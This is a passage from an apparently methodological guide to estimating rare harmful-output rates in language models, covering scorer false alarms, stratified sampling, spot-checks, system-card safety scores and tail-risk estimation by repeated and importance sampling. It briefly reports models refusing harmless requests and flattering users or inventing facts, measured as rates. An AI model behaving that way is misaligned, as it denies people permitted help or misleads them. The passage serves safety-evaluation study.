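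Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the calibration labels unevenly, after a small pilot, to shorten the interval. In this example the best division is about 66 harmless outputs for each harmful one. Even then, reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes at least 12,400 human labels on harmless outputs. Labelling that many randomly chosen outputs and counting the harmful ones would estimate the rate with a standard error of 0.06 points. So unless the calibration labels already exist, an evaluator whose scorer raises more false alarms than there are harmful outputs would do better to estimate the rate from human labels alone.

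A calibration set with no false alarms does not establish that the specificity is 100%. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 300 harmless outputs is compatible with a false alarm rate of 1%, twice the harm rate in the example. The AI reviewers study computes its intervals by redrawing the specificity from a binomial distribution around the observed 91 of 94. If the observed value were 94 of 94, every redraw would give 100%, and the intervals would reflect no uncertainty about the specificity. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing the error rates from Beta distributions with the Jeffreys prior, which allow for errors that did not appear in the calibration set. Its interval for the corrected difference between two experimental conditions included zero, and the paper does not base a headline result on it.

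### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones without estimating specificity separately. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the scorer labels both that sample and a much larger set. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for an improved version known as PPI++, which in terms of harmful outputs is

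estimated rate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (machine rate in the large set − machine rate in the sample).

The estimate starts with the rate of harmful outputs in the human-labeled sample, then uses the machine labels to adjust for chance differences between that sample and the large set. If the scorer flags 2% of the sample but only 1.4% of the large set, the sample probably has more than its share of harmful outputs, so the formula lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on the weight *λ*. As long as people label a random sample, the estimate is correct on average for any fixed weight, however bad the scorer is.

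A bad scorer just doesn't help much. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of machine labels, *m* human labels are worth *m*/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between human and machine labels on the same output. For yes-or-no labels,

*ρ*² = *J*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)].

As harm becomes rarer, *p* approaches zero but *q* falls only to the false alarm rate, so the correlation falls even though the scorer hasn't changed. The table shows what 1,000 human labels are worth when the scorer's sensitivity is 90%.

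| True rate | Worth of 1,000 human labels, specificity 99% | Worth of 1,000 human labels, specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5,900 | 7,900 |
| 5% | 3,700 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 1,700 | 5,200 |
| 0.5% | 1,400 | 3,800 |
| 0.1% | 1,100 | 1,700 |

Arawjo, whose evalstats package bases its tests on this method, suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using when *ρ*² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. The scorer with 99% specificity has a *ρ*² of 0.83 when the true rate is 20%, 0.28 at 0.5% and 0.07 at 0.1%, so whether it is worth using depends on the true rate of the model being tested.

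The standard error also depends on the weight *λ*. At a true rate of 0.5%, the best *λ* is about 0.31, almost exactly the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. With 1,000 human labels, this weight gives a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.22 from the human labels alone. The original form of the method fixes *λ* at 1, which gives a standard error of 0.32 points. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same sample, which at this rate contains only about five harmful outputs. The package's minimum of 15 human labels is much too low here, since 15 random outputs would include no harmful ones 93% of the time. Using the machine labels to choose which outputs people read is usually more efficient, provided that people also read some of the unflagged ones.

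### What was left after detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) ran into this problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, when they tried several ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, filtered its outputs with a separate classifier, and steered its word choices. They measured toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. Filtering both the training data and the outputs cut this share from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts.

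The researchers then asked people to rate 300 outputs from each version of the model, including many with high scores because a random sample would have contained few. Among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, people rated far fewer as toxic than the scores predicted, and the gap widened as the interventions became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of the outputs that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false positives.

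Texts that mention identity groups made up a disproportionate share of the false alarms. In the version trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Jigsaw had known of this weakness for years. Hartmann and colleagues recount that its early evaluations found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Other false alarms came from the test's 20-token limit, which could cut a word off after its first three letters, "ass".

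The measured-rate formula predicts some of this even if the scorer hasn't changed. In the earlier example, halving the rate of harmful outputs lowers the harmful share of flagged outputs from 31% to 18%. As an intervention succeeds, false alarms make up a growing share of the remaining flagged outputs. The interventions did succeed, since average human ratings and average Perspective scores fell together across the versions. Welbl and colleagues doubted only whether lowering the automatic scores further would make the model less toxic to human readers.

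False alarms can also create apparent differences between groups of prompts. After the heaviest data filtering, the automatically scored toxicity probability was 0.22 for prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for prompts in the English of white Americans. When people rated 100 outputs per group, average toxicity was 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with standard errors about as large as the averages, so there was no evidence of the same gap in the human ratings.

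### Whether judge models repeat the pattern

Recent tests suggest that language models used as scorers still react to identity terms, though not always by raising false alarms. The cleanest evidence comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate-speech detectors. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group named, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. Four current models labelled all the versions, with balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 95%.

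When the wording was the same, the differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared. The differences in the full suite came mostly from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations tended to treat the statements about women as personal dislike of an individual. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. If an intervention shifted a model's abuse from other groups to women, a scorer with this gap would report a drop in toxicity.

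This is encouraging about false alarms, but it can't show that they are rare enough, because only 96 of the templates are harmless. A scorer that made no mistakes on the 96 harmless sentences about one group could still have a false alarm rate of up to 3% for that group, six times the harm rate in the example.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for safety classifiers sold or released as guardrails. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of web sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, and two other guard models showed similar gaps. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. These figures can't be read as error rates on model outputs, because a pretraining filter had already flagged every sentence in the identity comparison, the wording differed between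 groups, and the annotators were deciding whether to remove a document rather than whether it was toxic.

Two other studies suggest the same. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged a sentence about coming out to one's parents, but Gemma 2 9B did not. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated how much each judge model's threshold for hatefulness shifts with the group a comment targets, and 82 of the 126 shifts were statistically significant. They went in both directions. The old problem seems to have become less uniform, so an evaluator can't assume that a new judge has Perspective's particular weakness or that it has none.

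### When an intervention changes the scorer's mistakes

Uncertainty about specificity matters much less when comparing two models than when estimating a single rate, provided that the scorer has the same error rates on both models. The false alarms then cancel, and the true difference is the measured difference divided by *J*. In the example, a measured fall of 0.2225 points divided by 0.89 gives the true fall of 0.25 points.

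An intervention that changes how a model writes can also change the scorer's error rate. Suppose that training leaves the true rate at 0.5% but makes the model mention sensitive subjects less often, which lowers the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.78%. The measured rate falls from 1.45% to 1.22%, as it would if the true rate had halved. If training does halve the true rate but the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.22%, the measured rate doesn't change.

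*Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote model responses as bullet points, news reports or stories while keeping their meaning. Human judgments barely changed, but the judge models' error rates did, and one style raised Llama Guard's false alarm rate by six percentage points. When the true rate of harmful outputs is near zero, a shift that large would hide any plausible effect of an intervention. Checking the judge against people beforehand doesn't rule this out, because *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges which agree more with people aren't necessarily less sensitive to superficial features.

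The Rogan-Gladen correction can make a comparison between two models less accurate if the evaluator applies the same pair of error rates to both. Lee and colleagues favour this correction partly because it stays valid when the harm rate changes, but that holds only if the scorer's mistakes depend only on whether an output is harmful. Fiedler tested what happens otherwise, using judge models to grade two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 on the answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on those from Qwen 2.5. Applying one correction to both models could reverse the sign of their estimated difference and give an interval that excluded the true value. These judges were far worse than the scorer in the example, and they graded accuracy, not harm. With a good scorer, dividing by *J* amplifies errors very little, but when the harm rate is near zero, the uncorrected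 difference in false alarms between the models is already large enough to mislead.

Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model and checking whether they differ. Near zero, this check requires a lot of labelling. Detecting a change in the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.78% with 80% power takes about 28,600 human-labelled harmless outputs per model. Reading only the flagged outputs from both models takes far less work, and those outputs include all of the false alarms. Scoring the outputs with a second classifier can also warn of a problem, since two safety classifiers sometimes give conflicting results about whether an intervention helped. However, matching results are weak evidence if both classifiers make the same mistakes.

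### Hosted scorers that change between studies

The scorer can also change while the model stays the same, as when Jigsaw retrained Perspective. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models in HELM. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 positions in the ranking changed. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model moved up from 35th place to 23rd.

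The models with the lowest rates changed less, but small changes near the floor are enough to reorder them. One Cohere model went from 1.9% to 1.8% and gained two places, while another went from 1.7% to 1.8% and lost two.

Mixing old and new scores within one study causes a further error. Many researchers sorted prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their published 2020 scores but got new scores for the model's continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring the prompts reduced the number of toxic ones from 21,744 to 11,676, so almost half of the old toxic group would no longer belong there. They also found that keeping the old labels made models look less toxic than consistent scoring did.

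Their remedy is to rescore all the outputs in a comparison with the same version of the scorer, and to keep a control set of fixed texts that a benchmark rescores whenever it adds a model. If each version of the scorer always gives the same text the same score, any change on the control set must come from a change in the scorer. The control set has to be large because a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.22%, enough to hide a halving of the harm in the example, changes only about two labels per 1,000 harmless texts. Judge models also add some noise because they can label the same text differently on repeated runs.

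Switching from Perspective to another hosted service doesn't remove the problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service uses a single name for its latest model, and OpenAI may replace the model without changing the name. They recommend openly released scorers with clear version numbers. An evaluator can store such a scorer with its instructions and threshold, and use it years later to score both old and new outputs.

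## Stratified samples and spot-checks

Most of a model's harmful outputs usually come from a small share of its prompts. An evaluator who knows roughly which prompts those are can sample them more heavily, correct for the uneven sampling, and estimate the overall rate of harmful outputs more precisely from the same number of outputs.

### The weighted estimate

The evaluator first divides the prompts into strata, which are groups to sample and estimate separately. Let *W*ₕ be the share of stratum *h* in the population of interest, such as a month of user requests, and let *p̂*ₕ be the rate in a random sample of *n*ₕ outputs from that stratum. The estimated overall rate is the weighted average

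*p̂* = Σ *W*ₕ*p̂*ₕ,

and its variance is

Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ.

Suppose 95% of user requests are ordinary and lead to a harmful output 0.1% of the time, while the other 5% touch on sensitive subjects and lead to one 5% of the time. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or 0.345%. Sensitive requests account for 72% of the harmful outputs, but only about 5% of the outputs in a simple random sample come from them.

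### Neyman allocation

To get the smallest variance from a fixed number of outputs, the evaluator should divide them so that one more output would reduce the variance by the same amount in every stratum. An extra output in stratum *h* reduces it by about *W*ₕ²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ². These reductions are equal when *n*ₕ is proportional to

*W*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)).

Under this rule, called Neyman allocation, the variance is the square of the sum of these terms, divided by the total number of outputs.

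In the example, the term is 0.0300 for ordinary prompts and 0.0109 for sensitive ones, so 73% of the sample should be ordinary and 27% sensitive. With *n* outputs in total, the variance is 0.00167/*n*, compared with 0.00344/*n* for simple random sampling. The stratified design therefore needs about half as many outputs for the same precision. The table compares this design with other ways of dividing the sample, all at a standard error of 0.059 percentage points.

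| Design | Ordinary share of the sample | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 95% | 10,000 |
| Strata sampled in proportion to use | 95% | 9,670 |
| Neyman allocation | 73% | 4,870 |
| Equal split | 50% | 5,940 |
| Mostly sensitive prompts | 10% | 26,600 |

Stratifying improves precision very little if the sample keeps the proportions found in use. Too much oversampling makes the estimate less precise than simple random sampling would, because any error in the rate for ordinary prompts has a 95% weight in the overall rate. This happens once ordinary prompts make up less than about 28% of the sample.

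The formula requires the rates the test is meant to measure, but a rough guess is good enough. If an evaluator guessed a 2% rate on sensitive prompts and the true rate was 5%, they would still need only 51% as many outputs as a simple random sample, compared with 49% if they had guessed correctly. A guess of zero is dangerous, however, because the formula then assigns no outputs to that group. If a small pilot finds no harmful outputs among ordinary prompts, the evaluator can avoid this by entering an upper confidence bound for their rate instead of 0%.

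Strata that separate the risky prompts more sharply can save more. Suppose the same overall rate of 0.345% came from 1% of prompts that failed 33.5% of the time and 99% that failed 0.01% of the time. Neyman allocation would then need only 6% as many outputs as a simple random sample, but few evaluators can predict failures that well before sampling.

The method also reduces the number of outputs needed to compare models. If a new model halves the rate in both of the original strata, detecting this with 80% power takes about 13,600 outputs per model with simple random sampling and about 6,600 with Neyman allocation.

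These calculations treat the weights as known. If sensitive prompts make up 10% of use instead of the assumed 5%, the overall rate is 0.59%, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the error in the weights. Usage logs are the best source of weights, but outside evaluators rarely have access to them. They can still publish the rate for each stratum so that anyone with better usage data can recalculate the overall rate.

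### Why an unweighted rate describes no real population

An enriched test set contains a larger share of difficult prompts than normal use does. If an evaluator divides all the harmful outputs by all the outputs, the result depends on that share. In the example, a set with equal numbers of ordinary and sensitive prompts would give a rate of 2.55%, over seven times the rate in use. The Neyman sample would give 1.40%. Neither figure is the rate for ordinary requests, sensitive requests or the mixture that users send.

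An unweighted rate can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model fails on 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 4% of sensitive ones. Its rate on the evenly divided set is 2.15%, so it looks safer than the first model, whose rate is 2.55%. Weighted by use, the second model's rate is 0.485%, and it would produce about 40% more harmful outputs than the first.

The overall rates in the Hawkins study are unweighted in this sense, since over 40% of the prompts came from a severe subset. Such a rate can still show whether a model's behavior on a fixed set of prompts has changed.

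### Reviewing what the scorer did not flag

A scorer can also create the strata. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 outputs, and a classifier flags 1,000 of them. People read all the flagged outputs and judge 400 (40%) to be harmful. They then spot-check the 99,000 unflagged outputs by reading a random sample of 500, and find nothing harmful.

The overall rate of harmful outputs could be higher than 0.4%. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, finding no harmful outputs in 500 reviews gives a 95% upper bound of just under 0.6% on the harmful rate among unflagged outputs. Up to about 590 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs could therefore be harmful, more than the scorer caught. The total could be anywhere from 400 to about 990, and the scorer's sensitivity could be as low as 40%.

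Lowering the bound for the unflagged group to 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews that find no harmful outputs. At most about 99 harmful outputs could then remain, so the scorer's sensitivity would be at least 80%. To show that the scorer missed no more than 40, a tenth of what it caught, the developer would need about 7,400 such reviews.

Each of the 500 outputs reviewed in the spot-check represents 198 unflagged ones, so finding one harmful output raises the estimated total from 400 to 598. The upper bound for the unflagged group rises to over 900. The developer shouldn't dismiss that output as an isolated mistake or treat 598 as a precise figure.

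Reading every flagged output helps show what went wrong, but it is an inefficient way to estimate the rate. Suppose the true rate among unflagged outputs is 0.1%. The developer's 1,500 reviews, with 1,000 on flagged outputs and 500 on the rest, give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Neyman allocation would assign about 200 reviews to the flagged group and 1,300 to the unflagged group, reducing the standard error to 0.09 points. A simple random sample of 1,500 outputs would give a standard error of 0.18 points.

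If the scorer gives graded scores, the developer can also divide the unflagged outputs into those just below the threshold and those far below it. Missed harm is probably more common just below the threshold, so the developer should review a larger share of that group. The developer still has to sample from the lowest scores, because a scorer that can't detect some kind of harm may score it near zero.

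The bounds also depend on random selection and accurate reviewers. The first 500 outputs in a file may all come from the same few prompts. Reviewers may read an output less carefully if they know that a scorer has passed it, so it helps to mix flagged and unflagged outputs and hide the scorer's labels.

### The chance that a spot-check finds a problem

If a problem affects a share *p* of outputs, a spot-check of *n* independent outputs includes at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it includes none, the result is a false certification. For 500 outputs, that probability of including an example is 99% if the problem's rate is 1%, 39% if it is 0.1% and 5% if it is 0.01%. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful outputs they read, *p* in the formula becomes 0.8*p*, and the chance of finding the 0.1% problem in 500 outputs falls from 39% to 33%.

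Spot-checks work much better when reviewers know which requests are likely to produce failures. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests about one subject and never on anything else, and the subject makes up 2% of use. The overall failure rate is 0.1%, so a sample of 500 outputs from all requests has a 39% chance of including a failure. A sample of just 60 outputs from requests about that subject has a 95% chance. The smaller sample cannot detect failures on other subjects, so reviewers should also read some outputs from the other requests.

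### Anthropic's scores approach the ceiling

Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes with its models, give an example of a developer adding new strata to a test near its floor. The main measure is the harmless response rate, so a floor in the failure rate appears as a ceiling. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 and 98.76% for Opus 4.1, so the failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

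*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 then reached 99.78% and calls the test saturated. Detecting another halving of the failure rate, from 0.22% to 0.11%, would take about 21,000 independent outputs per model.

The commentary suggests instead tracking how often models refuse harmless requests. That rate was already near its own floor, at 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

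Anthropic added higher-difficulty safeguard tests in its system card for the next Opus model, Opus 4.6. Harder prompts are an obvious remedy, but they have to be hard for the models being tested, and prompts that seem hard to their designer may not be.

Results for a later model, Mythos Preview, suggest that the harder prompts did not solve the problem. Its harmless response rate was reportedly 99.14% on them, similar to other models, and 97.84% on the standard prompts, so it failed on 0.86% of the harder set and 2.16% of the standard one. The two sets may have covered different subjects in different proportions, which would explain why the harder one had a lower failure rate. The harder set still had a floor effect. It reportedly had 1,000 prompts per category, but at a failure rate of 0.86%, detecting a halving within a single category would take about 5,400.

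### One category moves the total

On the standard prompts, Mythos Preview scored 1.43 points below Opus 4.6, which reportedly scored 99.27%. Almost all of the difference reportedly came from prompts about illegal and controlled substances, a newly added category. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of those prompts and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 5%.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Anthropic's later cards cover 16 policy areas. If Mythos Preview's test had about as many, all of equal size, an increase of 23 percentage points in one area's failure rate would account for the whole gap, and an increase of that size is consistent with the reported figures. On the same assumption, the average failure rate in the other areas was at most about 0.6%, so they stayed close to the floor while the overall score moved away from it.

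Scores for several later models moved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 includes Opus 4.8 for comparison, and the *System Card* for Fable 5.1 continues the series. The table gives failure rates, calculated from the harmless response rates. The last column is for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, where the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) includes guidance on handling risky subjects.

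| Model | Overall failure rate | Failure rate with the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2.73% | not given |
| Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | not given |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | not given |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | not given |
| Mythos Preview | 2.16% | not given |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

The test has changed since Opus 4.5, so the middle column is not good evidence that Anthropic's models have become much less safe. Comparisons between models in the same card are more reliable, and they do show a decline. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, both by far more than the stated margins of error.

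The cards attribute Opus 5's difference mainly to the subjects of illegal substances and disordered eating, and most of Fable 5.1's to illegal substances. The failures were typically partial. In one, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but then explained in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and says that many of the responses it counted as failures actively discouraged drug use.

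Strict grading can also move a rate away from the floor. Counting partial failures gives more failures to observe, which makes smaller changes detectable. It also changes what the rate means, because the rate now includes responses that many readers would consider good advice. Publishing separate rates for full and partial failures would keep the extra sensitivity without mixing the two.

Without the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 fails more often than its predecessor, Fable 5 (5.33% against 3.06%). With the prompt, both models fail much less often and at about the same rate (0.47% against 0.46%). The prompt may have removed the difference, or the remaining difference may be too small to detect at such low rates. Detecting a halving of the 0.47% rate takes about 10,000 outputs per model.

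Two newer models continue the pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5's, again mainly because of illegal substances. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that the smaller Haiku 5.5 reached 99.71% with a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt, so it failed 0.29% of the time.

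Haiku 5.5's results on other kinds of tests were far from the floor. When asked to write malicious code in Anthropic's coding tool, it refused 84.3% of requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. About 90 independent requests per model would be enough to detect a difference that large. Changing the task therefore left more room to measure improvement than the higher-difficulty prompts did for Mythos Preview, though refusing to write malware is a different behaviour from answering a harmful question safely.

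### Broken comparability over time

Adding strata, replacing stale prompts or tightening the grading makes a test more sensitive, but new scores then can't be compared directly with old ones. Fable 5's harmless response rate on claude.ai is 98.51% in the Opus 5 card and 99.54% in the Fable 5.1 card. Its failure rate fell by more than two-thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%, even though Anthropic had already released the model.

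Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates". Some scores are the same in both cards, including Fable 5's without a system prompt (96.94%) and Opus 5's on claude.ai. The first card shows Opus 5 and Fable 5 failing equally often on claude.ai, while the second shows Opus 5 failing three times as often as Fable 5.

Fable 5.1's card also replaces one of the tests that use longer conversations. The new test covers influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion. It includes less obvious manipulation that looks like ordinary work, and it counts partial help as harmful. If a later model scores lower on the new test than an older one did on the retired test, the new scenarios, the stricter scoring rule and the model itself could each have contributed.

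The usual remedy is to run both the old and new versions of the test on at least one model. If an unchanged model's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2% when the test changes, the test accounts for the increase. One model isn't always enough, because a new stratum may affect some models much more than others, as the substances category did with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It is better to rerun several older models. Anthropic did this with a test of safeguards against cyberattacks, testing four models on the revised set after removing two tasks and adding seven.

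Developers can also keep a fixed core of prompts and report its results separately from those of the additions. This keeps results on the core comparable while the additions make the test more sensitive. But the core becomes less useful as models reach its floor, and future models may be trained on its prompts if they leak.

### Small strata

Dividing a sample leaves fewer outputs in each part. Sixteen policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations, so 5,000 outputs spread evenly would put about 45 in each. A combination with no harmful outputs among its 45 could still have a true rate of 6.4%, so that result is a poor basis for saying that a model is safe on, for example, questions about weapons in Korean.

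Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of the overall estimate, so it assigns very few outputs to a rare category with a low failure rate, even if a single failure there could be catastrophic. An evaluator who needs a reliable rate for each category has to set a minimum sample size for each one and accept a less precise overall estimate.

A stratum with no observed failures reveals little, as the child safety results in Anthropic's cards show. Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all have a harmless response rate of 100% without a system prompt, so the test can't rank them. The cards give no margin of error for these scores. For Fable 5.1, which scored 99.90%, the margin is 0.15 points either way, so the interval extends above 100%, as Wald intervals can when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. An upper bound on the failure rate would be more informative.

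Longer conversations produce many more failures, but Anthropic's samples of them appear small. On conversations about suicide and self-harm, again without a system prompt, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 69% of cases (±9 points), compared with 61% (±10 points) for Opus 4.8. If these are ordinary 95% margins, each figure comes from about 100 independent conversations. Detecting a true difference of eight points with 80% power would take about 550 per model. Longer conversations cost more to run and grade, which limits sample sizes, so a test that avoids the floor effect can still miss important changes.

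Conversations in a small stratum may also resemble each other. The new influence-operations test uses 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the 160 conversations provide about as much information as 84 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, that number falls to about 29.

### Strata chosen after seeing the data

An evaluator who looks through the results before choosing the strata will often find a difference that isn't real. Harmful outputs can be grouped by subject, language, length, tone or the way the user framed the request. As with testing many categories, each grouping the evaluator tries adds another chance of a false alarm. If the report mentions only the grouping that showed a difference, readers can't correct for the others.

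Picking out the worst area causes a related error, even without a significance test. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1% in each of 16 areas, and the evaluator tests 500 prompts per area. The areas will average about five failures each, but the worst will typically have about nine. If the developer retrains the model to fix that area and retests it on new prompts, the count will probably fall back to about five even if the retraining did nothing.

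To avoid this, the evaluator can define the strata before collecting any outputs, or use half of the data to choose them and the other half to test them. If there are only a few harmful outputs, splitting the data may leave too few in each half. It's often better to treat the first result as a hypothesis and collect a new sample from the suspicious stratum alone, which takes relatively few outputs if the rate there really is high.

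Repeated results from new models also count as evidence. After illegal substances stood out with Mythos Preview, Anthropic named the area as a main reason for lower scores with Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The first result alone could have been chance, since any policy area might have had the worst result, but chance is not a plausible explanation for that many repetitions. A shared quirk in the grading is still plausible, because strict graders would penalise the same kind of harm-reduction advice each time.

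Selection can also bias a harder test set if a developer builds it from prompts on which an existing model has failed. Suppose each of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response from the existing model. The developer samples one response per prompt, gets about 100 failures, and keeps those prompts as the difficult set. A new model that is just as harmful would fail on about one of them, which looks like an enormous improvement. But the existing model would also fail on only about one if the developer sampled it again.

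Prompts differ in difficulty, so those chosen because the old model failed on them will usually be somewhat harder than average, but the original failures exaggerate how hard they are. The developer should discard the original responses and sample both models again. Even then, the set will favour the new model if the two models have different weaknesses, because it contains only prompts that were difficult for the old one. Using a third, unrelated model to choose the prompts makes the comparison fairer.

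## Estimating failures too rare for an ordinary test

Most safety tests sample only one or a few responses to each prompt. A prompt that draws a harmful response once in 10,000 tries will therefore almost always pass, just like a prompt that never draws one. The two prompts differ in their elicitation probability, which is the probability that one fixed prompt produces the harmful behavior in a single sampled response. Two models with zero failures on a test may have elicitation probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

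### Ten thousand responses to the same request

The simplest way to estimate a small elicitation probability is to sample the same prompt many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this for five open models, using the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT without jailbreak wording. They sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1.0. For comparison, they took one greedy response, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. A judge model graded each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted grades of 0.75 or more as harmful.

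| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of prompts with at least one failure, not the rate of harmful outputs, so it rises with the number of samples. The same is true of the toxicity probability that Gehman and colleagues calculated from 25 continuations. If all 313 requests had the same elicitation probability, 0.013% would be enough to produce the 74.0%, though the average must be higher if their probabilities differ.

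The greedy figure describes one fixed response per request, so it doesn't measure the rate at a temperature of 1.0 either. An evaluator would get that rate by dividing the number of harmful responses by all 3.13 million responses.

The share of requests with at least one failure matters if an attacker can retry a request thousands of times and recognise a useful answer. Models can also rank differently on this measure after many samples per request than after a few. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model's failures are concentrated in a few requests and the other's are spread thinly over many.

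Repeated samples from one prompt are independent if the settings stay the same, so the rule of three applies without a correction for clustering. If none of 10,000 responses is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the probability that the prompt elicits a harmful response is 0.03%.

### How many of the failures could be false alarms

Sampling 10,000 responses to a request also gives the judge 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If a model never produced anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests would still have at least one flagged response, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

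The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge did better than this. If false alarms were equally likely on every response, a rate of one per 10,000 would have flagged 63% of Olmo's requests, but only 17.9% had any flagged response. The false alarm rate on Olmo's responses was therefore at most about two per 100,000. At that rate, false alarms alone would flag about 18% of Llama-3.1-8B's requests, well below 74.0%.

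This argument isn't conclusive, because a judge can make more mistakes on one model's style than on another's. False alarms may also cluster on certain requests, such as those where a refusal discusses the subject at length. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors can distort their estimates. A person could check the count of requests directly with fairly little work. About 230 requests drew a flagged response from Llama-3.1-8B, so the person could start by reading one flagged response to each and read more only where the first was a false alarm.

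### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Even 10,000 responses give an imprecise estimate when failures are rare. If ten of them are harmful, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Importance sampling can give a more precise estimate from fewer responses. The evaluator samples from a second model that fails more often than the target model, then reweights each response to correct for the difference between the two models.

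Let *t*(*x*) be the probability that the target model writes response *x* to a given prompt, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the failure-prone model writes it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After drawing *k* responses from the failure-prone model, the evaluator estimates the target's elicitation probability as

(1/*k*) × Σ [*t*(*x*ᵢ)/*f*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ).

If the failure-prone model writes a harmful response 2,000 times as often as the target does, that response counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if the failure-prone model has some chance of writing every harmful response the target could write.

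Suppose the target fails on a prompt 0.01% of the time, the failure-prone model fails 20% of the time, and every harmful response is 2,000 times as likely from the failure-prone model. In 500 responses from the failure-prone model, the evaluator would expect about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 1/2,000, so the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, or 0.01%. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. If the evaluator sampled 500 responses from the target itself, there would be no failures 95% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 1.25 million responses to match the precision of importance sampling.

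That 2,500-fold saving depends on every failure having the same weight. In practice weights vary, and Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold saving. On StrongREJECT, estimates from 1,000 reweighted responses generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers also used 20 leading questions per behavior to measure how often two models flattered users or made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarer behavior.

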